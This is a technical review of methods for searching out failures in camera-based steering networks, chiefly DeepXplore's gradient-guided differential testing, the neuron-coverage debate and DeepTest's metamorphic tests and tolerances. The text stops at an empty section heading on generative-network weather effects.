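# Gradient-guided and scene-parameter search for worst-case failures of steering networks

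## Steering networks and how their output is judged

A steering network is a neural network that turns the image from a car's front camera into a steering command. Engineers usually train one to imitate a human driver. They record the driver's steering angle with each camera image and adjust the network until its output comes close to that angle. A trained network can follow a road for many kilometres and still steer the wrong way on an image that looks unremarkable to a person. Since about 2017, researchers have written programs that search for such images. Some use gradients to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the steering, then make the changes with the largest effect. Others vary properties of the scene, such as the angle of the sun, the density of fog or the position of a parked car, and redraw it with a renderer or simulator.

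Either way, the program needs a rule for deciding when steering is wrong. Nobody has a fully satisfactory rule for a single camera image, and the choice of rule affects every failure count in this field.

### DAVE-2, the Udacity data and what came after

Most automated cars split driving among modules for sensing, perception, planning and control, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). An end-to-end design replaces the last three with a single network. The best-known example is DAVE-2, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016 and soon renamed PilotNet. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) reports that most end-to-end systems were based on it.

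*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network that takes a wide strip of the picture from one camera behind the windscreen, mainly the road below the horizon, and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It uses 1/r because r becomes infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn. The image passes through a fixed normalisation layer, then five convolutional layers that pick out local patterns such as the edge of the road, and then three fully connected layers. The network has about 250,000 adjustable weights, which is very small by present standards.

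NVIDIA's engineers trained their steering network on about 72 hours of human lane-keeping. Competent drivers rarely drift towards the verge, so the recordings held few examples of how to recover, and small errors would gradually take the car off the road. The engineers therefore added images from two more cameras, to the left and right, and warped images to simulate other shifts and rotations. They labelled each added image with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the trained network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another.

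Outside researchers mostly lacked such a car and such recordings, but they had data from Udacity, an online teaching company that ran an open-source car project. One of its contests, listed as Challenge 2 in IEEE Signal Processing Society's *An Open Source Self-Driving Car* (2017), was to predict steering angles with deep learning. According to *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022), the recordings come from a small area, covering both directions of El Camino, a main road in California, and a lap around the block at Udacity's office. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) counts 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images. Each comes with the human driver's steering angle, scaled so that 1 means 25 degrees. Other works give about 101,400 training images, almost exactly three times as many, probably because they also count images from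 the left and right cameras.

Contestants published their networks, and early testing research used them. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built the testing tool DeepTest and applied it to the entries that had come second, third and sixth. Two of these compute each steering angle from more than one image. Rambo, the runner-up, uses the differences among three consecutive frames, and Chauffeur, which came third, uses features from the previous 100 frames.

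By 2020, NVIDIA's PilotNet no longer output a single steering angle. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), Bojarski, Chen and colleagues report that it output a trajectory, a path in three dimensions that a separate controller followed. Other successors to DAVE-2 predicted acceleration along with steering. The larger driving models of 2026 are tested on harder tasks than lane following. *LaWanle* (2026), a benchmark of 269 turns, covers six released driving models and the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It counts stalling as a failure, which can only apply to a car that also sets its own speed.

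Testing researchers still use small steering networks. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, put a DAVE-2-style network in control of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four networks of about 5,000 to 102,000 neurons to steer a simulated car at a fixed speed. They kept the networks small because proving anything about a network gets harder as its size grows. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives two more reasons why lane keeping interests software engineers: it matters for safety, and it suits controlled tests. It is an open question how far the failures of these small networks carry over to the larger models.

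### Why no single angle is right

An oracle is the rule testers use to decide whether an output is wrong. The oracle is trivial for a program that sorts a list. For a steering network, the closest thing to a correct answer is the angle the human driver used, but Tian and colleagues note that an image usually has no single correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations.

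NVIDIA's work shows several reasons why a recorded steering angle is an imperfect standard for judging a network's output. The drivers who recorded its data drifted within the lane, typically with a standard deviation of 20 cm. At a fork, going straight on and taking the exit can both be correct, so the 2020 PilotNet computed seven possible trajectories and left the choice to a navigation system. The same angle can also produce different paths, depending on the car's dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. The DAVE-2 training labels also depend on the engineers' choice to have the car return to the lane in two seconds. A one-second return would have given every off-centre image a sharper angle.

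One way around the problem is to let the network drive and observe what happens to the car. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator counted an intervention when the car was more than one metre from the lane centre. Such an oracle requires a simulator or a real car, and someone must still decide what counts as a failure. *LaWanle* counts leaving the drivable area, but not crossing a lane marking or running a red light. Distance from the human driver's steering angle is a poor replacement for measuring the driving itself, since *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that prediction error on recorded images does not necessarily correlate with driving quality.

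For recorded images, researchers have two main substitutes for an answer key. One is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs on related inputs relate to each other as they should. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists a paper on the idea from 1998. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of x can still check that a program gives the same result for x and π − x. For steering, the metamorphic relation might be that light fog should barely change the angle. The tester takes a recorded image (the seed image), adds fog, runs the network on both versions and reports a failure if the two angles differ by more than a set tolerance.

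Differential testing instead compares several programs built for the same task. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied it to neural networks in *DeepXplore*, reasoning that if one network steers left on an image while others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. They trained their three steering networks, all variants of DAVE-2, on the same Udacity data.

Metamorphic and differential testing fail in different ways. A metamorphic test passes a network that makes the same steering error on the seed image and the altered one. It also raises a false alarm when the alteration calls for different steering, as a large rotation of the image may. Differential testing needs no relation between images, but it misses errors that all the networks share, which seem especially likely when the networks have similar designs and identical training data. It also doesn't show which network is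 wrong when they disagree. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2026 paper on testing with several cooperating programs, still calls the oracle problem a major bottleneck.

Much then depends on the tolerance. If it is tight, harmless wobbles count as failures; if it is loose, dangerous errors pass. Ghalan and colleagues derive theirs from the width of the lane. Their simulated lane is 3.5 m wide and their car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. A constant steering error Δδ, in radians, moves a car sideways after T seconds by about

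y = v²T²Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. With y = 0.668 m, v = 8.94 m/s (20 mph), L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the largest error the lane can absorb comes to about 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. The soft spot is T, the time for which an error persists. They fitted it to the steering bias at which simulated laps began to leave the lane. Speed enters as a square, so with the same T the limit at 40 mph would be only about 0.2 degrees.

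This limit applies to errors that last. A test that used the single worst frame instead rejected some networks that drove cleanly, because a brief error hardly moves the car if the next frames reverse it. Any test on still images can make the same mistake, since it judges each frame separately.

### The four parts of a search

Any search for failures combines a space of allowed changes, a quantity to maximise, a procedure for moving through the space, and an oracle. The quantity is a graded score that guides the procedure, such as the number of degrees by which an alteration moves the steering, while the oracle only classifies each result as a failure or not. The two need not concern the same thing. In DeepXplore, the score also rises when an image activates neurons that earlier tests had left inactive, which has no direct bearing on whether the car steers correctly.

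Pei and colleagues open with a road image on which a DAVE-2-style network correctly steers left. On a slightly darker copy, the network steers right, towards the guard rail. (They describe a crash, but this is inferred from the steering output on an image.) A search for such a copy could subtract the same number a, between 0 and 100, from every pixel, where 0 is black and 255 is white. The score would be how far the steering moves to the right of its value on the seed image, and the oracle would report a failure when this movement exceeds the tolerance.

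A grid tries a = 10, 20 and so on up to 100, which takes ten runs of the network. Tian and colleagues used the same steps in the opposite direction, brightening each picture by 10 to 100 in steps of 10. Random search draws ten values of a from the same range. Suppose, for illustration, that the network fails only when a lies between 42 and 47. The grid steps from 40 to 50 and misses the failure. Ten uniform random draws have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance, or about 40%, of landing in that band at least once.

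Gradient search uses the network's internals. One backward pass, the same kind of calculation used in training, gives the derivative of the steering with respect to every pixel. Darkening lowers all pixels equally, so the change in steering per unit of darkening is the negative sum of these derivatives. The program takes a small step in the direction that raises the score, recalculates and repeats. DeepXplore's lighting option works similarly, using the mean of the pixel gradients to choose between darkening and brightening. If the steering drifts steadily to the right between a = 0 and a = 42, the search reaches the band, but if there is a small hump at a = 15, it may stop there without reporting a failure.

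When only one quantity varies, a finer grid is enough and a gradient is hardly worth computing. Gradients become more useful as the number of quantities grows. Ten settings for each of six quantities make a million combinations, whereas one backward pass gives the slopes for all six. This works only if the tester has the network's weights and every step from the six quantities to the pixels has a derivative. Subtracting a constant has one, but the fog and rain effects that Tian and colleagues added with Adobe Photoshop don't provide one.

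People using grids may also be tempted to test only the strongest setting. In road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues began each kind of alteration at severity 5 and tried milder levels only after a failure. With darkening, their network steered too little in a bend at severity 5 but drove successfully at severity 4. Starting at severity 5 saves a great deal of driving, but it assumes that stronger alterations are worse. In their tests on recorded images, the error rose steadily with severity for 32 of 42 camera alterations, but it peaked at a middle level for two, lightning and a zigzag pattern. The car passed the road tests for both at severity 5, so it never drove with the milder versions.

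Ghalan and colleagues found a clearer case by blending clear and altered images of the same view. For a network trained only on clear weather, full-strength low sun shifted the average steering by 0.37 times the tolerance, while a 60% blend shifted it by 1.87 times. They use the blend result to explain why this network left its lane on every low-sun lap. That conclusion seems premature, since the laps ran at full strength, where the calculated shift was within the tolerance. Still, the result shows that the worst setting can lie in the middle of a range and suggests that average deviation from the clear image is an imperfect oracle.

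The imaginary band from 42 to 47 shows how an average differs from a worst case. The average failure rate is the share of allowed darkenings that make the network fail, here 5 in 100, while the worst-case failure rate is the share of images with at least one such darkening. If every image in a test set had a band like this one, the average rate would be 5% and the worst-case rate 100%.

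## Gradient ascent across several networks

DeepXplore combines differential testing with gradient search. It starts from an ordinary image on which several networks agree and changes it step by step, following gradients, until one network gives a different answer from the rest, so nobody has to label the result. Pei and colleagues tried the method on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, labelling photographs, steering a car, and spotting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. The search also favours images that activate previously unused neurons. This preference started its own line of research, and researchers still dispute its value.

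### The search, step by step

DeepXplore calculates gradients through every network it tests, so the tester needs the weights of all of them. The calculation resembles training with the roles swapped. In training the images stay fixed and the weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Pei and colleagues describe the method for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes such as "car" and "face". One search goes like this:

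1. Take a seed image that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network at random to push away from that class.
3. Pick a neuron that no test has activated so far.
4. Calculate a score that rises when the chosen network becomes less confident of class c, when the other networks become more confident of it, and when the chosen neuron's output grows. Then calculate the gradient of this score with respect to every pixel.
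5. Adjust the gradient so that the step changes the image only in a permitted way, for example by making all of it lighter or darker.
6. Multiply the adjusted gradient by the step size and add it to the image.
7. Run all the networks on the new image. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the image as a test, record which neurons it activated and move on to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

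The program works through the seeds, repeatedly if necessary, until its tests have activated the share of neurons that the tester asked for.

The score for an image x is

score(x) = Σ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

where Fᵢ(x)[c] is the probability that network i assigns to class c, j is the network to push away, the sum covers all the other networks, and fₙ(x) is the output of the unused neuron n. Suppose that networks A, B and C think an image shows a car with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and that the program is pushing C away. With λ₁ = 1, and leaving the neuron aside, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. If a darker version lowers C's probability to 0.3 and leaves A and B unchanged, the score rises to 1.4.

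The tester sets four numbers. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on lowering the chosen network's confidence and less on maintaining the confidence of the others. A larger λ₂ puts more weight on activating new neurons and less on producing disagreement. The step size s controls how far the image moves at each step. Large steps can jump back and forth across a peak in the score, while small ones take longer to reach it. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds the threshold t, so raising t makes every neuron harder to activate. For the steering networks, Pei and colleagues used λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1, s = 10 and t = 0, which they chose by trial to produce both many disagreements and high coverage.

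### Disagreement about an angle

The formula does not fit a steering network, which outputs a single number rather than class probabilities. The obvious adaptation is to replace each probability with the steering angle. The search then pushes one network's angle in one direction and the others' in the opposite direction.

The stopping rule is harder to adapt. Two steering networks almost never output exactly the same angle, even when they effectively agree, so unlike with classifiers, the experimenter has to choose a threshold for how large a gap counts as a disagreement. Pei and colleagues reported results for three steering networks without stating their threshold. In their guard-rail example, the networks steer in opposite directions, which is a disagreement under any threshold. Their totals are harder to interpret, since a threshold of half a degree would produce many more disagreements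 than one of five degrees.

*Arguing Machines* (2017) gives an explicit rule for a similar comparison. It describes a Tesla Model S in which a separate neural network ran alongside Autopilot. The system summed the difference between the two normalised steering suggestions over one second (30 samples) and notified the driver when the total passed a threshold, so a momentary disagreement had little weight. DeepXplore can't use such a rule because it alters one image at a time and has no following frames to sum.

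### Three permitted changes to an image

Unrestricted gradient ascent would change each pixel separately and produce faint coloured noise that no camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only three kinds of change to an image, each simulating something that could happen to a camera.

The lighting constraint makes every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, with the sign of the average gradient setting the direction.

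Another constraint confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if an attacker had covered part of the lens. Each pixel inside the rectangle follows its own gradient, so the rectangle can take on whatever pattern makes the networks' outputs diverge, which makes it more like a specially designed sticker than a leaf or a splash of mud.

The last constraint simulates dirt. At each step the program picks a tiny patch at random, darkens it if this would raise the score, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Over many steps the image collects scattered dark specks.

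The example images in the paper show all three kinds of change, but Pei and colleagues used only the lighting constraint in every other experiment on images, including the one behind their main table of results. This greatly affects what can be concluded about gradients from those results. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and a gradient is valuable because it picks out a useful direction among so many. The lighting constraint allows only two directions, lighter and darker. With a step size of 10, the program can only add or subtract 10, 20, 30 and so on from every pixel value in the seed image. Since pixel values run from 0 to 255, it can reach about 50 different images before the picture turns completely black or white.

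A tester could run the networks on all 50 without gradients or access to the weights. The gradient search might miss a disagreement that running all 50 would reveal, because it can step back and forth between two levels of brightness. The program picks a new unused neuron at every step, which shifts the score a little and may break this cycle. The gradient does save some runs by choosing the more promising direction, though computing it requires an extra backward pass through every network. The disagreements that DeepXplore found under changed lighting are therefore real, but they are weak evidence that a gradient was needed to find them.

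The method is more useful when each pixel in a rectangle can change separately, or when the alteration has many adjustable properties. In a 2019 version of the paper, Pei and colleagues acknowledged that their three constraints cover only a small part of what happens to real images. They noted that gradients for snow and rain are difficult to compute and that realistic shadows from other objects remained an open problem. They mentioned training a generative network to imitate such effects as one remedy, since a program can differentiate through a network. Later researchers also calculated gradients with respect to properties of the scene itself.

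### What it found in three steering networks

The three steering networks were similar. The first copied DAVE-2 and had 1,560 neurons. The second also had 1,560 neurons, but it left out DAVE-2's first normalisation layer and began training from normalised random weights. The third had fewer layers and 844 neurons, and it used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to make a network less dependent on any one of them.

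Pei and colleagues trained the networks on a random 80% of 45,567 Udacity images and took their seed images from the remaining 20%. Consecutive frames of a driving video look very similar, so a random split leaves many test images with a near duplicate in the training set. This probably inflates the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, where the mean squared error was below 0.001. It also means that the search started from roads and lighting that the networks had seen in training.

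From 2,000 seeds for each network, DeepXplore produced 1,720 disagreements for the copy of DAVE-2, 1,866 for the version without the normalisation layer and 1,930 for the version with dropout. If it saved at most one image per seed, it succeeded on 86%, 93% and 97% of them. These percentages count seeds for which some change of brightness caused a disagreement, so they don't show how often the networks would disagree under ordinary changes in light. They also don't show how many separate faults the networks have. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality for images, since small changes to an image that causes a disagreement yield many more with the same underlying cause.

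On a laptop, the search took about half a second on average to find the first disagreement between steering networks. This time hardly depended on the step size, staying between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds for steps from 0.01 to 100. That is surprising, because changing the brightness by 10 takes a thousand steps of 0.01 but only one step of 10. Fixed overhead, such as setting up the gradient calculation, may take up most of the half second. Or the networks may have been so close to disagreement on many seeds that an invisible change was enough. In that case many of the disagreements may be small, but we can't tell without a stated gap between the angles.

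### What disagreement misses

Pei and colleagues considered shared errors a minor problem in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Their own three steering networks, however, were all trained on the Udacity recordings. If those recordings contain no snow, for instance, none of the networks has learned to steer in it, and all of them may follow a line of slush off the road.

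The scoring formula adds to the problem because, with λ₁ = 1, it moves the search away from images that confuse all the networks equally. Suppose again that C is the network to push away from A and B, and that darkening the image lowers each network's confidence by 0.1. The terms for A and B fall by 0.2 in total and the term for C adds 0.1, so the score drops by 0.1. With λ₁ = 2 the gain and loss cancel, and the score rises only when λ₁ is above 2. Pei and colleagues tried λ₁ = 3 on the steering networks and found the first disagreement about as quickly as with λ₁ = 1. But no setting can make the program report an image on which all the networks give the same wrong answer.

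A separate experiment shows how much the networks must differ for the search to work. Pei and colleagues trained variants of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and made each variant differ from the original in one controlled way. They then counted the steps to the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds:

| Difference between the two networks | Average steps to the first disagreement |
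|---|---|
| 1 filter per convolutional layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per convolutional layer | 19 |
| 5 training passes over the data | 454 |
| 40 training passes over the data | 210 |
| 1 training image out of 60,000 | none found within 1,000 steps |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |

A small difference in design made the networks disagree much sooner than a large difference in training data did. Two networks with the same design agreed for hundreds of steps even when one had trained on 10,000 fewer images, though they may well have been right for most of that time. A developer who retrains a network on slightly more data and compares it with the old version will therefore learn little from this test, even if both versions have serious faults.

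According to *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022), another main difficulty of differential testing is finding out which of the disagreeing networks is wrong. When Pei and colleagues needed labels for the new images, they used the majority's answer. For digits, the majority was right often enough for this to be useful. They added 100 images labelled this way to the training data of three digit-reading networks and trained them for five more passes. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added random images or adversarial ones (images altered very slightly to cause an error).

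A vote works less well for steering. If three networks output 3 degrees left, straight ahead and 3 degrees right, no two agree. A tester could take the middle value, but at a fork that may point the car at the barrier between the two roads. The majority can also be wrong, because the one network that disagrees may be the only one that has detected the guard rail. Engineers who average the outputs of several networks expect such disagreements and don't treat each one as a fault.

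Some later tools avoid these difficulties by testing one network at a time, which leaves no doubt about which network's output changed. DLFuzz, published in 2018, searches for small changes to a seed image that move the network's output away from its output on the original, while also activating new neurons. But it misses the same kinds of failure as a metamorphic test.

### The case for neuron coverage

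The other half of DeepXplore's score, the term that activates unused neurons, comes from an analogy with ordinary software. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. A random 32-bit input matches that number about once in 4.3 billion tries. Testers who measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run, can see that the faulty line has never run, so they know where to look.

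Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of code process every image and what the network has learned lies in its weights. In the experiments of Pei and colleagues, ten random inputs were enough to run 100% of the code. They proposed counting neurons instead. The neuron coverage of a set of tests is

coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons).

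A picture that activates five of a network's eight neurons has a coverage of 62.5%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this measure to counting which statements of a program have run. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses the analogy, arguing that a test is more likely to reach a faulty statement if it runs more of the program, and that tests of a network should likewise cover the possible patterns of neuron activity.

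Pei and colleagues found that ten random road images activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the steering networks, which suggested that ordinary test images leave most of a network untested. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, two pictures of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for two pictures of different digits, so the set of active neurons reflects what is in the picture. DeepXplore's tests also activated about a third more neurons than the same number of random or adversarial images.

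These results do not show that tests with higher coverage find more errors. The difference between digits would appear in any network that tells them apart, even one with no faults. It is also unsurprising that a program designed to activate neurons activates more of them than random selection does.

In the most direct test of the coverage term, Pei and colleagues compared searches from 2,000 digit images with the term off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), and ran the comparison three times. With the term on, coverage rose by just over one percentage point each time, and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14% (from 871 to 776 in one run). They consider the loss acceptable because the images became more diverse. They measure diversity as the summed pixel difference between an altered image and its seed, which rose by 7% to 30%.

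That is a strange definition of diversity, because it measures how far each altered image is from its seed, not how much the altered images differ from one another. This experiment also used only the lighting constraint, so the distance mainly reflects how much lighter or darker the images became. The result shows that the coverage term led the search to make larger changes in brightness and find fewer disagreements. It provides no evidence that the search found new kinds of error.

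### The evidence against it

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. For the figures of 2.5% to 3.9%, Pei and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to the range 0 to 1 and counted a neuron as active only above 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and reports finding further errors after coverage was complete. The threshold probably explains much of the difference in coverage. Coverage can't guide the search once it is complete, and DeepXplore reached that point on the steering networks in about 12 seconds with only 12 seed images, excluding the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

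Full coverage also means less for a network than for a program. It requires each neuron to exceed the threshold at least once, regardless of which other neurons are active, but a network's output depends on how strongly its neurons respond and in what combination. Two tests could activate every neuron in a layer of 100, but the layer would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns even if each neuron could only be on or off.

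Researchers soon questioned whether coverage had anything to do with the errors found. In exploratory experiments reported in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found adversarial images throughout the space that coverage measures divide into cells, in cells of every kind. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found errors because they searched for them, and that the high coverage was incidental. DeepXplore is open to this objection because its score directly rewards disagreement.

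Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term that raises neuron coverage to existing methods of making adversarial images. The resulting tests were worse, as higher coverage came with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular output classes. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended another study and confirmed its finding that coverage-driven methods uncover fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient towards an error.

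Research on coverage continued after these results. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that use some form of coverage to generate, select or assess tests. In DeepTest, for example, Tian and colleagues used it to choose which alterations of a road image to combine. Guo and colleagues still list the relation between coverage and the actual aims of testing as an open problem, eight years after DeepXplore. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review of a refined version of the measure, based on whole layers and the distribution of their outputs.

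The best recent evidence in favour of neuron coverage comes from steering. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing a small set of inputs to label from a large unlabelled collection. For steering, they used four networks and the Udacity images, in eight settings that included blurred, noisy and adversarial images. They chose 50 to 200 images at a time and counted those on which the network's steering angle differed from the human driver's by more than a given tolerance, averaging over 11 tolerances from 0 to 25 degrees.

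Choosing images for neuron coverage was among the best methods in six of the eight settings. On average it found 66 wrong angles per 125 images, against 38 for random choice. Its relative advantage is probably larger, because at a tolerance of 0 almost every image counts as wrong, which adds about 11 to both numbers. On one of the DAVE-2 variants, it found fewer errors than random choice. It did best on a collection in which half the images were adversarial, finding 122 wrong angles per 125 images. That result is hard to reconcile with Pei and colleagues' claim that adversarial images activate no more neurons than random ones.

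The same method did badly on classifiers. Across 22 settings with digits, film reviews and Android apps, it found about 9 misclassified inputs per 125, while random choice found about 16. Zhang and colleagues recommend neuron coverage for finding errors in tasks like steering, but for classifiers they recommend a method that looks for inputs unlike the training data. They do not establish why the two kinds of task differ. One possible reason is that most of the recorded driving is nearly straight, so unusual neuron activity in a steering network often occurs on sharp bends, where errors tend to be larger.

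Images chosen in this way are a poor guide to how well a network steers overall. When Zhang and colleagues used them to estimate a network's accuracy on the full collection, the estimate was off by 20 percentage points on average, the worst result of any method they tried on steering, compared with 1.6 points for random choice. Their experiment used existing images, whereas DeepXplore uses coverage to guide the creation of new ones. But in DeepXplore's own tests on digits, the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements.

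## Metamorphic tests on altered camera images

DeepTest applies metamorphic testing to one steering network at a time. Tian and colleagues counted the errors it reported at a range of tolerances. For one set of simple image alterations, the count fell from 23,391 at the tightest tolerance to 3 at the loosest.

### The grid and the coverage search

Besides its Photoshop fog and rain, DeepTest has seven simpler alterations with ten settings each:

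| Alteration | Settings |
|---|---|
| Shift | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes, in steps of 10 |
| Enlargement | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
| Shear (slanting the image sideways) | factor of −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Contrast | every pixel value multiplied by 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Brightness | 10 to 100 added to every pixel value, in steps of 10 |
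| Blur | four kinds of filter, with ten different settings in all |

The grid increases brightness and contrast but never decreases either, so it would have missed DeepXplore's darkened guard-rail image.

Tian and colleagues used a greedy search to combine alterations, keeping whatever helps at each step and never undoing it. The program takes a seed image and applies two randomly chosen alterations with random settings. If the result activates neurons that no earlier test has activated, the program saves it as a test, adds it to the stack of images to alter, and puts both alterations in a queue. Until the queue is empty, the program takes one alteration of each new pair from it and picks the other at random, so it retries alterations that have already helped with this image. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program moves on to the newest image on the stack, so an image that already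 has two alterations may receive two more.

The search raised neuron coverage with few images. From 100 seeds it kept 254 images for the convolutional part of Chauffeur, and these activated 88% of its neurons, whereas 7,000 images from the plain grid activated 75%. For Epoch, 221 images activated 51%, compared with 41% for the grid. Even leaving aside the doubts about neuron coverage, the search is not directed towards the alteration that would disturb the steering most, because the program looks for unusual neuron activity and checks the steering angle only afterwards.

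### A tolerance based on the network's own error

Tian and colleagues accept an altered image if

(h − a)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where h is the human driver's angle for the seed image, a is the network's angle for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a number that the tester chooses.

This metamorphic relation is unusual because it does not use the network's output on the seed image. It can therefore catch errors that the network makes on both the seed image and the altered one, but those errors can be wrongly attributed to the alteration.

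A scaled angle of 1 means 25 degrees, so the rule allows an error of up to 25 × √(λ × MSE) degrees. Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. At λ = 5, the tolerance is 12.5 degrees for Rambo, 13.7 for Chauffeur and 17.7 for Epoch. The least accurate network gets the widest tolerance, so an error of 15 degrees exceeds the limit for Rambo but not for Epoch. At λ = 10, Epoch's error would have to exceed 25 degrees, the whole steering range on one side.

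These tolerances are much larger than the 0.84 degrees that Ghalan and colleagues calculated for a lasting error at 20 mph, but they may be overstated. The steering networks in DeepXplore had mean squared errors below 0.001 on Udacity images, so 0.05 to 0.10 looks too high for networks that placed well in Udacity's contest. If those figures are actually root mean squared errors, the tolerances at λ = 5 are about 3 to 6 degrees.

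### Alterations that change the right answer

Rotating a road image by 30 degrees tilts the horizon and makes a straight road lean to one side. Someone would have to look at the rotated image to judge how the car should steer, and the human driver's angle for the original image is no longer a reliable reference. DeepTest therefore filters the settings of its seven simple alterations. It keeps a setting, such as rotation by 30 degrees, only if the network's mean squared error over all images altered in that way differs from its error on the originals by no more than a number ε. With ε at 0.03, for example, the filter would discard all images rotated by 30 degrees if that rotation raised the error by 0.2, and keep all images rotated by 3 degrees if that rotation raised it by 0.01.

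An alteration can raise a network's average error because it changes the correct steering or because the network handles it badly. If brightening by 100 ruined a network's steering on most images, the filter would discard that setting as an unfair test, along with all evidence of the failure. The filter leaves only scattered errors under alterations that the network mostly handles well, so a low error count is ambiguous. Tian and colleagues report no rotation errors for Rambo or Chauffeur, which could mean that both networks handled rotation well or that the filter removed every rotation they handled badly.

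They did not filter the fog and rain images, because they reasoned that neither condition should change the steering. They also did not filter the images from the coverage search, which combine several alterations. Their retraining experiment suggests that this mattered, since adding fog to a set of images raised Epoch's mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.18. With ε at 0.03, the filter would have rejected fog for that network.

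In the same experiment, they retrained Epoch with about two thirds of the foggy and rainy images. On the remaining third, its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. As in DeepXplore, the random split of the images probably makes these results look better than they are.

### Counts without a denominator

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, Tian and colleagues report 6,339 errors:

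| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple alterations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations from the coverage search | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Rambo in fog accounts for 65% of the total. The unfiltered alterations together account for 95%.

Tian and colleagues do not state how many altered images they tested, so these numbers are error counts, not failure rates. If Rambo received one foggy version of each of Udacity's 5,614 test images, 4,112 errors would be a failure rate of 73%. With ten foggy versions of each, the rate would be 7%. Only the coverage search has a plausible denominator. If its errors come from the images it kept in the earlier experiment (254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo), the failure rates are 35%, 29% and 77%. These rates are high, but each image has at least two alterations,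 some of which may well have changed the correct steering angle.

The team also reviewed the reported errors and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. The share was 8% for the simple alterations and below 1% for fog. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. They checked only the reported errors, so they would have missed any dangerous steering that a wide tolerance let through.

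The counts fall steeply as λ rises:

| λ | Simple alterations (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The choice of tolerance affects which weakness seems worst. At λ = 1, the simple alterations seem by far the biggest problem, but at λ = 10 almost all of their errors have disappeared, while nearly a third of the fog errors remain. Most errors under simple alterations were therefore only a little over the limit, while many fog errors were very large. Publishing the count at several tolerances, as Tian and colleagues did, gives readers much more information than publishing it at only one. The count also depends on the filter. At λ = 5, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the count for simple alterations from 95 to 641.

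### Snow and rain from a generative network

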